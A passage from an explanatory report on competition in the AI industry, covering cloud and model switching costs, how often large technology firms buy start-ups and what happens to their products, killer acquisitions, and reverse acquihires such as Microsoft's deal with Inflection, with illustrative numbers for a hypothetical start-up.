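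The sale also created new conflicts of interest. Cursor, a large customer of Anthropic and OpenAI, now belongs to SpaceX, which competes with them in models. That could make them less willing to offer Cursor good prices or early access. But Anthropic has rented chips from SpaceX, and because the two companies need each other, both may show restraint.

### Other clouds and other models

Cloud providers say that customers have plenty of choice. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) calls the market "intensely competitive", citing heavy investment by Amazon, Google, Oracle and newer companies. It adds that Google's cloud grew faster than Amazon's or Microsoft's in the last quarter of 2025. Microsoft was defending itself to a regulator, and the three largest providers still have about 63% of the world market, by Kirkwood's figures. But its claim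 doesn't necessarily contradict the CMA's findings, because providers can compete hard for new customers while earning high profits from existing ones who would find it expensive to leave.

A start-up gets most of the benefit of that competition before it has built anything. At that point, it could protect itself by making its software easy to move to another cloud provider. Suppose this costs Waybill an extra $20,000 at the start and cuts the later cost of moving from $100,000 to $40,000. The extra spending pays off only if Waybill has more than a one-in-three chance of moving one day. About half of young firms fail within five years and very few cloud customers ever switch, so most founders can reasonably skip this expense, even though the start-ups that succeed are then locked in.

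Specialist chip-rental firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius are an alternative for companies that train models. They can be much cheaper than the largest clouds, and their business is renting out computers rather than selling products that compete with their customers'. But they did not solve the shortage of early 2026, and they are less useful to a company like Waybill. In 2025 the CMA found that renting AI chips was not a substitute for ordinary cloud services, and that only a small number of customers, mainly model developers, rented them. Waybill could run its model on Nebius's chips but would probably keep its database and its customers' accounts with its existing cloud provider.

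Changing models is far easier than changing clouds. Waybill can run its 10,000 old invoices through a different model for $200 and compare the answers. If an engineer then spends a week adjusting the instructions, the move costs about $4,200 in total. Waybill's bill is $240,000 a year, so a discount of less than 1% would cover that cost over the same two-year period as before. When several models do the work equally well, a model company that charges much more than its competitors will therefore lose customers, as Anthropic lost Lindy.

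A coding company has fewer suppliers to choose from, because its customers want the most capable models. The companies that make those models also sell coding tools, so even if it switches to a cheaper supplier, it will still be buying from a competitor. Easy switching may even encourage suppliers to compete with the start-up. In the example of the $90 coding tool, the model company stayed out of the start-up's market only because it was making $60 on each programmer using the start-up's tool. If the start-up can move them all to another model within a week, that $60 is no longer a reason to stay out.

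## How often do large digital firms buy start-ups, and what becomes of the products?

Incumbents buy most start-ups for far less than the $60 billion SpaceX paid for the maker of Cursor. In the 2010s Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft together bought four or five companies a month, and the pace has since roughly halved. The five firms make fewer than one in twenty purchases of AI companies. Most of the products they buy disappear within a few years, but few of those purchases look like attempts to remove a competitor.

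### Counting the deals

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to tell the US competition authorities about large deals before closing them. In 2021, the threshold generally started at $92 million. The FTC ordered the five firms to list the deals they had not reported under the Act. *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021), the FTC's report, counted 819. These included 91 patent purchases and 101 "hiring events", in which a firm hired at least a quarter of another company's or team's non-sales staff within a year. Excluding patent purchases, hiring events and the smallest deals leaves 616, or about five a month.

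Most of the 616 deals were small, with about 65% costing between $1 million and $25 million. Where the FTC knew how many non-sales staff moved to the buyer, the number was usually ten or fewer. Between 39% and 48% of the acquired companies were less than five years old.

Researchers outside government have to rely on press reports and commercial databases. *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025) counts 362 purchases by the same five firms from 2015 to 2023, or 3.4 a month. The rate fell from 4.9 a month in the first three years to 1.8 in the last three. *Big Tech’s AI Shopping Spree* (Çavuş) gives more recent figures from a tracker run by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation critical of corporate power. The tracker lists about 48 purchases by large technology firms in 2019, 13 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, of which 15 were related to AI. Some of the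 2025 deals were not full takeovers.

Public records miss many purchases. In 2019 the five firms made 64 deals that they did not have to report, excluding hiring events and patents. If 89% of these were purchases of companies or their assets, as over the whole decade, there were about 57 such purchases, more than the 48 of all sizes in SOMO's tracker. Part of the early decline in purchases may also reflect deals missing from the databases. Bottan and Gautier's figures imply a fall from about 59 purchases a year in 2015–2017 to about 40 in 2018–2020, while the FTC's count fell only from 69 a year to 64 in 2019. The later fall is larger and appears in several sources. Çavuş attributes the low point of 2023 to high interest rates and tougher US merger enforcement.

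### Who buys AI companies

The five firms buy technology companies often, but they make a small share of all such purchases. *How Do Top Acquirers Compare in Technology Mergers?* (Jin, Leccese and Wagman, 2022) covers nearly 42,000 purchases of majority stakes in technology companies between 2010 and 2020. The five firms made 595 of them, or 1.4%. They averaged 119 each, compared with 41 for 25 other large technology companies and 79 for the 25 largest private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them at a profit. Since 2018 these private equity firms have bought more technology companies per firm than the five have.

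The five differ more clearly from the private equity firms in what they buy. Their targets were about 8 years old on average, compared with 19 for the private equity firms. About 27% of the companies they bought sold mainly to consumers, compared with 3% for private equity. The five are therefore more likely to be interested in a young start-up than their share of all deals would suggest.

Jin and colleagues also found that new buyers did not arrive more slowly in a line of business after one of the five had bought a company in it, and concluded that purchases do not shield the five from competition. But a new buyer is not necessarily a new start-up, and the data leave out start-ups that nobody bought. Ginger Zhe Jin has worked as a consultant for two companies in the sample.

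The most detailed count for AI companies comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Acquiring AI Companies* (Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl, 2024) reports 4,354 AI deals with an American buyer or target from 2014 to 2023. The yearly number rose from 225 in 2014 to a peak of 828 in 2021, then fell to 494 in 2023. The report's more detailed yearly table has slightly higher figures and a total of 4,586.

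More than half of these deals were AI companies buying companies that did not work on AI, as when Uber bought the food-delivery service Postmates. Only 2,010 were purchases of AI companies. These purchases grew much faster than the overall figures, from 34 in 2014 to 445 in 2021, before falling to 301 in 2023. Some of the growth may come from labelling, because the data depend partly on how companies describe themselves.

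The 2,010 purchases were spread over 1,446 buyers, an average of 1.4 each, and 82% of the buyers bought only one AI company. Apple bought the most, with 30, followed by Microsoft with 21, Alphabet with 18, Meta with 14 and Amazon with 6. Together, these five firms made 89 of the purchases, or 4.4%. Over half of the buyers that were not AI companies themselves were in information technology. A buyer for Waybill is therefore more likely to be a maker of accounting or freight software than Google.

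More recent figures are less reliable. Corum Group's *The Surging AI M&A market* (2025) reports that deals for AI companies rose from 430 in 2020 to 1,277 in 2024. Corum advises companies on such deals, and its 2020 figure is nearly double CSET's 239, so the two series cannot be combined. Corum's figures do suggest that the decline after 2021 did not last.

| Source | Buyers | What it counts | Period | Deals | Per month |
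|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Five largest firms | Unreported deals of $1 million or more, without hiring events and patents | 2010–2019 | 616 | 5.1 |
| Jin and colleagues | Same five | Majority purchases of technology companies | 2010–2020 | 595 | 4.5 |
| Bottan and Gautier | Same five | Purchases on the public record | 2015–2023 | 362 | 3.4 |
| Çavuş | Large technology firms | Purchases, including some partial ones | 2025 | 25 or more | 2.1 |
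| Corrigan and colleagues | 1,446 buyers | AI companies, with a US buyer or target | 2014–2023 | 2,010 | 16.8 |

### What share of AI start-ups is sold

None of these counts tracks AI start-ups from first funding to exit, so the share that is sold can only be estimated. When CSET collected its data, PitchBook listed about 40,900 AI companies worldwide. The 2,010 companies bought over ten years equal about 5% of that total. The true share is probably higher, because many of the listed companies were young and may still be bought, and because CSET left out deals with no American party.

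Another approach is to compare one year's purchases with the same year's new companies. About three-quarters of the purchased AI companies in CSET's data were American, which suggests that about 220 American ones were bought in 2023. Stanford's AI Index counted 897 newly funded American AI companies that year, or roughly four for every one bought. The true share bought may be higher, because most companies sold in 2023 had started several years earlier, when investors were funding fewer AI companies. Or it may be lower, because some of the companies sold had never raised venture capital and so aren't comparable with the newly funded ones.

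Few start-ups list on a stock market. Among US venture-backed companies in all industries, there were about 28 sales for every listing in 2025. If AI start-ups follow the same pattern, about 25 of every 100 that raise money would be sold and one would list. The other 74 would close or stay private, but the data do not separate those two outcomes.

On these figures, the chance that one of the five largest firms buys a given AI start-up is about 1%. But where the price was public, those five firms paid an average of $1.5 billion for a technology company, while buyers outside the top groups paid an average of $298 million, according to Jin and colleagues. If the same averages applied to AI companies, the five would make 4.4% of the purchases but account for about a fifth of the spending.

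That estimate is very uncertain because 73% of the deals in the data have no public price and a few huge ones raise the average. The FTC had access to undisclosed prices, and most of the deals it studied cost less than $25 million. Waybill's founders are unlikely to sell to one of the five, and even less likely to do so at a large profit.

### Buying a stake instead of the company

Counts of acquisitions usually leave out deals in which a large firm buys only part of a company. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI and holds about 27% of its for-profit arm. Google reportedly owns 14% of Anthropic, and Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, according to Çavuş. The FTC's count of 819 deals excludes 160 financial investments.

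*Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) argues that Google has moved from buying companies to investing in them, which attracts less attention from regulators. In PitchBook's data, Google's purchases fell from 39 in 2014 to 3 in 2024. Its investments rose from 20 in 2010 to a peak of 743 in 2022, and have stayed above 600 a year since.

However, many of these investments are not stakes, because PitchBook also counts grants and places on training programmes. Google for Startups, which often provides advice or cloud credits without taking shares, accounted for 58% of Google's investments between 2015 and 2024. If that share applied in 2022, about 310 investments came from other parts of the company, such as its venture fund GV. That is still eight times the number of companies Google bought in 2014.

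It is less clear that the investments replaced the purchases. Amazon also increased its investments, from 12 companies in 2014 to 227 in 2024. But Apple and Meta bought fewer companies too, and neither ever invested in as many as 50 a year. Something else, such as the risk that regulators would object, must explain at least their part of the decline.

For shareholders, a stake is also a poor substitute for a sale. If Google pays $10 million for new shares in Waybill, the money goes to the company, which can spend it on staff and computing. If Google bought the whole company, it would pay the founders and seed investors directly.

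### AI companies as buyers

Model companies and other AI start-ups now also buy start-ups. In 2025 OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, for a reported $3 billion. The deal collapsed, reportedly because Microsoft would not make an exception to its agreement with OpenAI, which gave it access to the technology of any company OpenAI bought. Google then hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and Cognition, another AI coding company, bought the rest of the company for an estimated $250 million.

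AI companies were already buying one another before the generative AI boom. CSET counted 9 such deals in 2014, 131 in 2021 and 69 in 2023, though the counts include purchases by large firms such as Microsoft. DataRobot, which sells machine-learning software, bought ten AI companies over the decade, as many as Salesforce did.

The largest recent deals are worth far more than any in those years. The price SpaceX paid for Cursor's maker was equal to more than half of the $109.0 billion disclosed for all sales of US venture-backed companies in 2025. A count of deals gives that purchase the same weight as the purchase of a five-person team.

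Having more potential buyers should help founders even when an incumbent wins. Suppose Waybill is worth $300 million to Google and $100 million to the next most interested buyer. Google needs to offer only a little over $100 million. If a model company would pay $250 million, Google has to offer more than that. But the Windsurf case suggests that a model company that depends on an incumbent for money and computing may have accepted terms that make it harder to bid.

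### What becomes of the products

Most products disappear after one of the five largest firms buys the company. Bottan and Gautier tracked 327 companies bought between 2015 and 2021. By January 2025, only 19% still offered their product under its own name and on its own website. Another 12% had become part of one of the buyer's products. In 48% of cases the product, company name and website had all gone, and in a further 13% the buyer had announced that it was ending the product. They could not establish what happened to the remaining 9%.

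Microsoft kept or absorbed 44% of the products it acquired, including those of several game studios that still publish under their own names, while Apple kept or absorbed only 8%. A product's status can also change over time. Of 89 products still available in January 2024, 69% were in the same category a year later, and most of the others had been absorbed into the buyer's own products.

Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch had earlier studied 175 purchases by the same firms between 2015 and 2017. They too found, according to Jin and colleagues, that many products were no longer sold or updated under their original names. Gautier and Lamesch concluded that the firms mainly used purchases as a substitute for their own research and development. Similarly, SOMO's tracker shows that nearly 67% of the websites of companies bought between 2019 and 2025 no longer work. This is a rough measure, though, because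 a product may survive inside another one. Microsoft, for example, bought Peer5, which made video streaming more efficient, and used its technology to improve Teams.

A product may close for ordinary reasons, such as having too few customers or a buyer who wanted the technology or the engineers. When a team of eight joins Apple to work on the iPhone, nobody is left to maintain its old app. Many of the products would have failed anyway, since about half of young businesses do not last five years. That figure is only a loose comparison, though, because start-ups that attract a large buyer are probably better than average.

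Some start-ups have no product for the buyer to discontinue. DeepMind had not released one when Google bought it for $650 million in 2014. It has since become the centre of Google's AI work and develops the Gemini models. Nobody knows what DeepMind would have built as an independent company, and the same is true of every start-up that is bought.

### Buying a product to shut it down

A killer acquisition is a purchase made to shut down a product that could have competed with the buyer's. It can be profitable because competition lowers the two companies' combined profits. Suppose a start-up has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, it will earn $25 million, and an incumbent with a similar product will lose $40 million, partly because both will have to cut their prices. The start-up is worth 20% of $25 million, or $5 million, to its owners. Keeping it off the market is worth 20% of $40 million,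 or $8 million, to the incumbent. Both sides gain from a sale at any price between $5 million and $8 million, but customers lose a possible alternative to the incumbent's product.

Jin and colleagues reason that killer acquisitions should be expensive, because the buyer has to pay more than the start-up could expect to earn alone. In this example the price is under $8 million, because Waybill will probably fail. The low prices in the FTC's study therefore do not rule out killer acquisitions, but they are not evidence of them either, because an incumbent that valued Waybill's engineers at $8 million would pay the same price and might also close the product.

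To tell the two motives apart, researchers need to know what would have happened to the product under a different owner. In a 2021 study, Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated this for drugs by comparing projects bought by companies that had an overlapping drug with projects bought by companies that did not. Only the first group of buyers had a competing product to protect. Because all the projects had changed owner, the disruption of a sale should affect both groups.

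Buyers with an overlapping drug were 23.4% less likely than other buyers to develop the one they had bought. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions.

An example with 1,000 purchases shows how a gap of 23.4% can lead to the lower estimate. Suppose 227 of the buyers have an overlapping drug, and the other buyers develop 20% of their projects. Buyers with an overlap then develop 23.4% fewer, or 15.3%. If some of them shut down every project they buy and the rest behave like buyers without an overlap, the ones that shut everything down must make up 23.4% of the 227. That is 53 purchases, or 5.3% of the total. But 80% of those 53 projects would have been dropped anyway, so about 11 drugs are lost per 1,000 purchases.

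No comparable estimate exists for digital firms. It is fairly easy to establish whether two drugs treat the same disease in the same way, and public records show how far each has got in testing. Software products are harder to compare because they change quickly, and a large digital firm sells so many that almost any start-up's product overlaps with one of them.

Bottan and Gautier instead checked the 40 products whose closure the buyer had announced by 2024 for two warning signs, a similar product owned by the buyer and a closure soon after the purchase. Of the 36 products with enough information, 21 closed in the calendar year of the purchase or the year after, and the buyer had a similar product in 9 of those 21 cases. Those 9 cases are under 3% of the 327 purchases, and Bottan and Gautier conclude that potentially problematic cases are relatively rare.

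The true figure could be higher because the test excludes the 156 products that vanished without an announcement. If a quarter of those also met both conditions, as 9 of the 36 did, the total would be 48, or about 15% of purchases. That estimate is probably too high, since a buyer that wanted only the staff has little reason to announce anything. Meeting both conditions does not prove a bad motive, and a buyer with a bad motive could still close a product more slowly. In 2020 Apple bought Fleetsmith, which helped companies manage their Apple devices. It closed the service two years later and suggested its own version to customers, among other alternatives. David Bottan works for RBB Economics, a consultancy that advised Google on an earlier merger, but the method is simple enough for others to repeat.

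Other evidence suggests that removing competitors is not the usual motive. A killer acquisition requires a product close to the buyer's own, yet Jin and colleagues found that the five firms made a smaller share of their purchases in their original line of business than other top buyers did. Lines of business are only a rough guide to which firms compete, however. *Serial Acquisitions in Tech* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Ederer, Regina Seibel and Timothy Simcoe on eight large technology firms. Patenting increased in the fields where these firms had bought companies, and other inventors cited the acquired patents more often than similar ones. This suggests that much of the technology stayed in use, though patents are weak evidence of whether customers had fewer products to choose from.

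An acquisition can also weaken competition when the buyer keeps the products on sale, so a test based on closures would miss some cases. Google bought the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit in 2021 and launched its own Pixel Watch the following year. Fitbit's products stayed on sale, but Google later removed features, including the web dashboard, and the founders left. Blankertz and colleagues take this as a sign that Google may never have intended to develop the business.

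The estimate for drugs may apply better to some AI companies than to others. A drug project can take years to replace, and patents may stop anyone from copying it. A rival to Waybill needs only a few million dollars and a model it can rent or download, so an incumbent that closed Waybill might soon face another company like it. Closing a company with a rare and expensive frontier model would remove a competitor for much longer.

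## Why do large firms hire an AI start-up's team instead of buying the company?

A firm that wants only a start-up's engineers could offer them jobs. Large digital firms have often bought the whole company instead, which means paying its investors as well. Since 2024 they have also hired the leading staff of several prominent AI start-ups and licensed the technology without buying the companies, an arrangement known as a reverse acquihire.

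The best explanation for why large firms hire a start-up's team instead of buying the company is that a purchase would have led to a merger review. Scarce talent and the start-ups' need for money help explain why these deals happen, but not why the firms don't buy the company.

### The ordinary acquihire

Suppose Waybill has spent its $3 million seed round and cannot raise another. Google would pay $6 million to get the eight engineers, but does not want the invoice program. It buys the company, giving $3 million to the investors and $3 million to the engineers in shares that they receive over four years. The investors could not have stopped the engineers from resigning and joining Google directly, in which case Google could have given them the whole $6 million, or $375,000 more each.

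Most acqui-hired companies had venture capital and could not have raised another round, according to Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012). Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, interviewed people in the industry to find out why engineers accept acqui-hires. The main explanation is a social norm. Engineers want to keep a good reputation with investors, as John Coyle explains in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012), and they may need investors again for their next company. A sale also saves face. One investor said "it's a lot cooler to say you 'sold' your company", even if everyone lost money.

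A sale also makes the engineers' sacrifice seem smaller, because the investors are paid directly and people tend to mind a loss more than a gain they never received. Tax can favour a sale too, because gains on shares may be taxed less than wages. In 2013 there was no settled rule for dividing the price, but Coyle and Polsky expected a norm to develop that investors get their money back, which in Waybill's case is the $3 million.

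Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, cite a study by Chatterji and Patro of 98 technology acquihires between 2009 and 2013. The deals were small, bringing in about six workers on average. Most cost between $2.5 million and $7.5 million, or roughly $0.4 million to $1.25 million per worker for a team of six. About 90% of the workers stayed for more than a year.

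Employees who join a firm when it buys their start-up tend to leave sooner than those it hires in the ordinary way. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, compared the two groups using US Census data and found that the acquired employees left more often. Kim argues that this is because ordinary hires choose their new employer, while most acquired staff have no say. For example, Eric Jackson, an executive at PayPal, learned of its sale from the television news.

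According to Bar-Isaac and colleagues, the gap in Kim's data appears only after a couple of years, and over three years ordinary hires were 15% more likely to still be there. Using LinkedIn profiles, Ng and Stuart found a larger difference, with acquired employees staying for 1.75 years and comparable direct hires for 3.1. An earlier draft by Kim notes that buyers try to prevent early departures with shares that employees receive only if they stay, usually over three to four years. Many people evidently leave anyway, although someone who leaves after 1.75 years gives up about 56% of the shares if they arrive evenly over four years.

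Both studies cover all kinds of start-up acquisitions, including those where the buyer wanted the product, so the figures may not be typical of acquihires. They may also overstate departures after the newer AI deals, because each employee in a reverse acquihire decides whether to accept a job offer, which Kim's argument implies should produce a better match. The first of these deals were made in 2024, too recently for a three-year comparison.

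### How a reverse acquihire works

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, is unusually well documented because Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, investigated it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the contracts but leaves out most of the sums. *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025), a law review article on how start-up investors get their money out, gives the main figures.

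Inflection and its shareholders first agreed not to sue Microsoft for recruiting the staff, and Microsoft paid $30 million for this release. The job offers depended on that agreement. Microsoft then hired almost the whole team of about 70, including two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Each person left Inflection and signed a new contract, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted.

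Microsoft also paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence, so Inflection could keep using its technology and license it to others. Microsoft said it needed the licence so that the people it hired could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Microsoft had itself invested in Inflection's earlier funding rounds.

Two further agreements helped what remained of Inflection keep operating. Microsoft increased the company's line of credit and removed restrictions on how it could spend the money. Microsoft also lent back some of its newly hired engineers for technical support during a transition. Inflection appointed a new chief executive on the day of the announcement and shifted to selling to businesses. Five months later, it limited the number of free messages people could send to Pi, to reduce the load on its chips.

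The other deals vary in how much the buyer paid, how many people moved and how much of the company was left. The table includes Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, although Meta bought a 49% stake rather than a licence. The figure for Google's payment in the Windsurf deal comes from press reports at the time.

| Deal | Date | Reported sum | People who moved | What became of the company |
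|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Almost all of about 70 staff | Turned to business customers |
| Amazon–Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | Founders and others, about 66% of staff | Stopped competing in large models |
| Google–Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Founders and about 30 staff | Kept operating, but stopped competing in large models |
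| Meta–Scale AI (49% stake) | June 2025 | About $14 billion | Chief executive and some leading technical staff | Remained legally independent |
| Google–Windsurf | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Chief executive and other leading staff | Cognition bought the rest for an estimated $250 million |
| Nvidia–Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder, several executives and senior engineers | Remained independent and sought $650 million to rebuild |

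Reuters put the Groq deal at $17 billion, while other outlets reported $20 billion. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests that only the larger figure may include the cost of hiring, but nobody has established this. Nvidia later made a similar deal with Poolside, a model developer, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 people.

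These sums are far larger than those in the acquihires of the early 2010s. Microsoft paid about $9 million per Inflection employee, Nvidia $55 million per person from Poolside, and Google more than $80 million per person from Character.AI. But these figures do not measure what an engineer is worth, because they include payments for technology and to investors, and leave out salaries and shares at the new employer.

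Investors often do well from these deals. Character.AI used Google's money to buy shares from investors and employees and to fund its continuing business. Scale AI was due to pay its shareholders a $12.8 billion dividend from Meta's money. But investors aren't guaranteed a payment, because the buyer is not buying their shares. When Apple hired staff from the start-up Prompt AI in 2025, investors reportedly did not get all their money back (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025, *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*).

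Hiring away a start-up's team weakens the company that remains. Alexandros Kazimirov, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, concludes that of the three start-ups in the 2024 deals, only Character.AI has stayed afloat. All three had to stop competing in large language models and develop applications instead. A company that keeps the legal rights to its model can still fall behind within months, because the people who knew how to improve the model have left.

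### Hiring people to keep them from a rival

*Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) shows that an acquihire can put people in the wrong jobs even when the incumbent and the start-up sell unrelated products. In its model, two equal firms compete with each other, and a start-up operates in a separate market. Either firm can buy the start-up and move the staff to the buyer's own products. The staff may be a good or a bad match for a firm, and each firm knows only its own match.

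Suppose each large firm earns $100 million and the start-up earns $10 million on its own. A firm that is a good match for the team would earn $30 million more by using it, and its rival would lose $20 million. A firm that is a bad match would gain only $6 million from the team, less than the $10 million the start-up earns on its own, so that firm should leave the start-up alone.

But the firms find out about the start-up one after the other. If the first firm does not buy, the second gets its chance, and it will buy if it has a good match. The start-up will accept $10 million from either firm, because it can't expect more by waiting. A first firm with a bad match loses $4 million by buying. If it waits, it risks losing $20 million. It will therefore buy whenever

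chance that the rival is a good match × loss if the rival buys > loss from buying

which in this example means a chance above 4/20, or 20%. At 25%, the expected loss from waiting is $5 million, so the firm pays $10 million for a team that is worth $6 million to it. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. The team would have produced more in the start-up, and much more at the rival if the match there was good.

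A firm that bought a patent for the same reason could correct the mistake by licensing it to the rival, and both would gain, but it can't license its employees in the same way. The same limit applies in the reverse acquihires. For example, Groq can still license its chip designs to other companies, but it can't send them the engineers who left.

In the model, banning acquihires would not necessarily help customers. A ban is most likely to help when good matches are neither rare nor very common. In the example, no firm hoards when the chance of a good match is below 20%, so only good matches lead to a purchase. At 25%, the first firm always buys, and three-quarters of the purchases are bad matches. At 90%, it still always buys, but only one purchase in ten is a bad match. Customers also lose the start-up's product in every acquihire, so even a good match may leave them worse off.

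Talent hoarding can also make jobs less secure. In a version of the model with a second period, a recession may hit both firms. Hoarding always increases hiring beforehand, and it may increase layoffs if bad times are likely or tend to hit both firms together. A firm has less reason to keep workers it does not need once its rival cannot afford to hire them. Benkert and colleagues think hoarding may have contributed to the technology layoffs of 2022.

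The model predicts the most hoarding where a few large firms compete, especially a dominant firm and a challenger. It predicts less where there are many competitors, where firms bid at the same time or where the start-up can bargain hard. A few large firms do compete in AI, but the best-known deals fit the theory poorly. Every large technology firm knew about Character.AI and Groq, so none could hope to reach them before its rivals had heard of them. The theory better fits small teams like those the five largest firms bought in the 2010s, at a rate of several a month.

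Employees can also leave, which Caminade and colleagues, economists at the consultancy Analysis Group, give as one reason to worry less about these deals. But acquired staff in Ng and Stuart's data stayed for 21 months on average, and keeping a strong team from a rival for that long could matter when new AI models appear every few months. Nobody has measured how often AI teams do less useful work after such a deal.

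### Gaining power over wages

Bar-Isaac and colleagues ask why a large firm that wants only a start-up's people would pay its investors, a question that also puzzled Coyle and Polsky. They argue that the start-up is the main competitor for those people's labour, so buying it removes that competition and lets the large firm pay lower wages.

The basic model has one large firm, one start-up and one employee. Suppose the employee's work is worth $500,000 a year to the start-up and $550,000 to the large firm. Neither firm can pay her less than $200,000 a year. She enjoys working at the start-up enough to give up $100,000 a year to stay.

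If the large firm tries to hire her directly, the two employers bid against each other. The start-up can afford to offer up to $500,000. Because she enjoys her job there, the large firm would need to offer $600,000, which is more than her work is worth to it. She stays, and the start-up has to pay her $450,000 to match the large firm's best offer. Counting that enjoyment, she is $550,000 better off.

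Now suppose the large firm buys the start-up first. Without the large firm, the start-up would have paid her $200,000 and made $300,000, so its owners will sell for $300,000. The large firm then offers her $200,000, and she has no better alternative. The large firm spends $500,000 in total for work worth $550,000. The owners are no worse off than they would have been without the large firm. She loses her $100,000 of enjoyment and is $350,000 worse off than if the two had bid for her. The total value of her work and her enjoyment also falls, from $600,000 to $550,000.

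Acquihiring is cheaper even when the employee would be worth hiring directly. If her work were worth $650,000 to the large firm, hiring her directly would cost $600,000, while buying the start-up and paying her the minimum would cost $500,000. The direct offer costs $100,000 more because it has to compensate her for leaving a job she enjoys.

In a more general version of the model, the large firm may prefer buying to hiring even if the employee doesn't care where she works. The firm can threaten to poach her if the start-up refuses to sell. Since the owners would then have to pay her far more, they accept a lower price. The model also predicts more acquihires among small companies. It fits the evidence on departures, because people who loved working at a start-up are likely to leave for another one. Kim's explanation, that acquired workers never chose their new employer, fits that evidence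 too.

The theory assumes that few employers can make full use of the person's skills. Bar-Isaac and colleagues note that competition from other potential buyers would weaken the motive. This seriously limits how well the theory applies to AI, where the CMA found strong competition and large pay packages for people who can build models. A famous researcher at Character.AI could have had offers from several companies, while a less well-known engineer with specialised skills may have had only one or two.

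The theory also explains why a firm would buy a start-up rather than hire its staff directly, but in a reverse acquihire the firm does hire them directly. The licence fee and release in such a deal may still weaken competition for staff much as a purchase would. In the Inflection deal, Microsoft paid the company and its shareholders to accept the loss of the staff, and a start-up that has agreed to this will not bid to keep them. No study has yet tested whether employees in these deals earn less than they would have after a bidding contest.

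### Why not buy the whole company?

Speed is one reason to prefer a licence to an acquisition. Microsoft and Inflection signed a letter of intent on 1 March 2024 and announced the deal on 19 March. The software company Adobe waited fifteen months for permission to buy the design company Figma before giving up in December 2023. A delay that long could leave an AI company's product out of date by the time the buyer gets it. The CMA noted that technology in this field quickly becomes obsolete unless people keep developing it.

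A firm that needs scarce staff also gains from taking a whole team. The CMA concluded that Microsoft got people from Inflection who shared projects, priorities and ways of working and could start on its products immediately, which it could not have achieved by recruiting them one at a time. Buying Inflection would have brought the same team, but Microsoft said it had no use for the rest of the company. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, with its users and trademark. That explanation is plausible for Inflection, though a buyer can also close or sell the parts it does not want, as large firms have often done.

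Some start-ups were struggling to fund themselves. Adept's founders were reportedly tired of raising money. According to Caminade and colleagues, the CMA found that Inflection had limited ability to raise the capital it needed and that its chatbot, Pi, was not gaining users. Inflection had built what it called one of the world's largest computing clusters with Nvidia and CoreWeave, but without enough income, it found it harder to pay for computing than to get chips. Microsoft acquired access to clusters as part of its arrangements with Inflection.

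Judging by the sums paid, only some of the companies seem to have been in trouble. Microsoft paid $650 million for a licence and release, about 16% of the $4 billion at which investors had valued the start-up. Amazon reportedly paid Adept about a third of the start-up's valuation of just over $1 billion. By contrast, Google paid 2.7 times Character.AI's valuation of $1 billion. According to Kazimirov, Groq had raised $750 million at a valuation of about $7 billion a few months before its deal, so Nvidia paid 2.4 to 2.9 times that valuation. The Next Web gives a valuation of $3.5 billion, which would make the premium larger.

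Groq expected $500 million in revenue and reportedly had no plans to sell. Its chips run trained models, so it competed directly with Nvidia. A firm might pay a premium because Groq's engineers could improve the firm's own chips, or because it wanted to stop Groq from taking its customers. Kazimirov accepts that both are possible. Nvidia told The Next Web that the deal showed how the American system rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers, but this does not explain why Nvidia chose a licence instead of buying the company.

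The need to rescue a failing start-up also cannot explain why a large firm would hire the team instead of buying the company, since large firms can buy failing companies and US merger guidelines make allowance for such cases. Broughman and colleagues therefore consider the structure "an end run around the antitrust laws". They point out that the deals were large enough to justify the expense of an ordinary acquisition, which would have required a filing with the authorities. Executives at Meta and Scale AI were reportedly worried about attracting regulators' attention.

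The timing supports this explanation. Broughman and colleagues count five US challenges to start-up deals between 2011 and 2019, and fourteen between 2020 and 2023. Start-up deals rose from 2% to about 15% of significant merger investigations. The count is approximate because they used ChatGPT to search the agencies' press releases, and a research assistant checked only four of the years. Several large deals also collapsed under regulatory pressure before the first reverse acquihires of 2024.

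Reverse acquihires have continued since American enforcement became more lenient, which is some evidence against the explanation that firms use them because they fear antitrust review. The law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes a permissive period in which American authorities let through a series of large technology purchases, including one of about $25 billion. If fear of review were the only reason for reverse acquihires, they should have become rarer.

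Large firms seem to hire an AI start-up's team instead of buying the company mainly to avoid merger review. All the hiring firms in the table are among the largest in the industry and attract close attention from competition authorities. Nvidia had more to fear from a review than most buyers, because buying Groq would have meant buying a direct competitor in a market it dominates. SpaceX had no comparable position in coding software, and it bought the maker of Cursor. The hiring firms probably also wanted to move quickly and had little interest in the rest of the start-up's business.

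### When hiring counts as a merger

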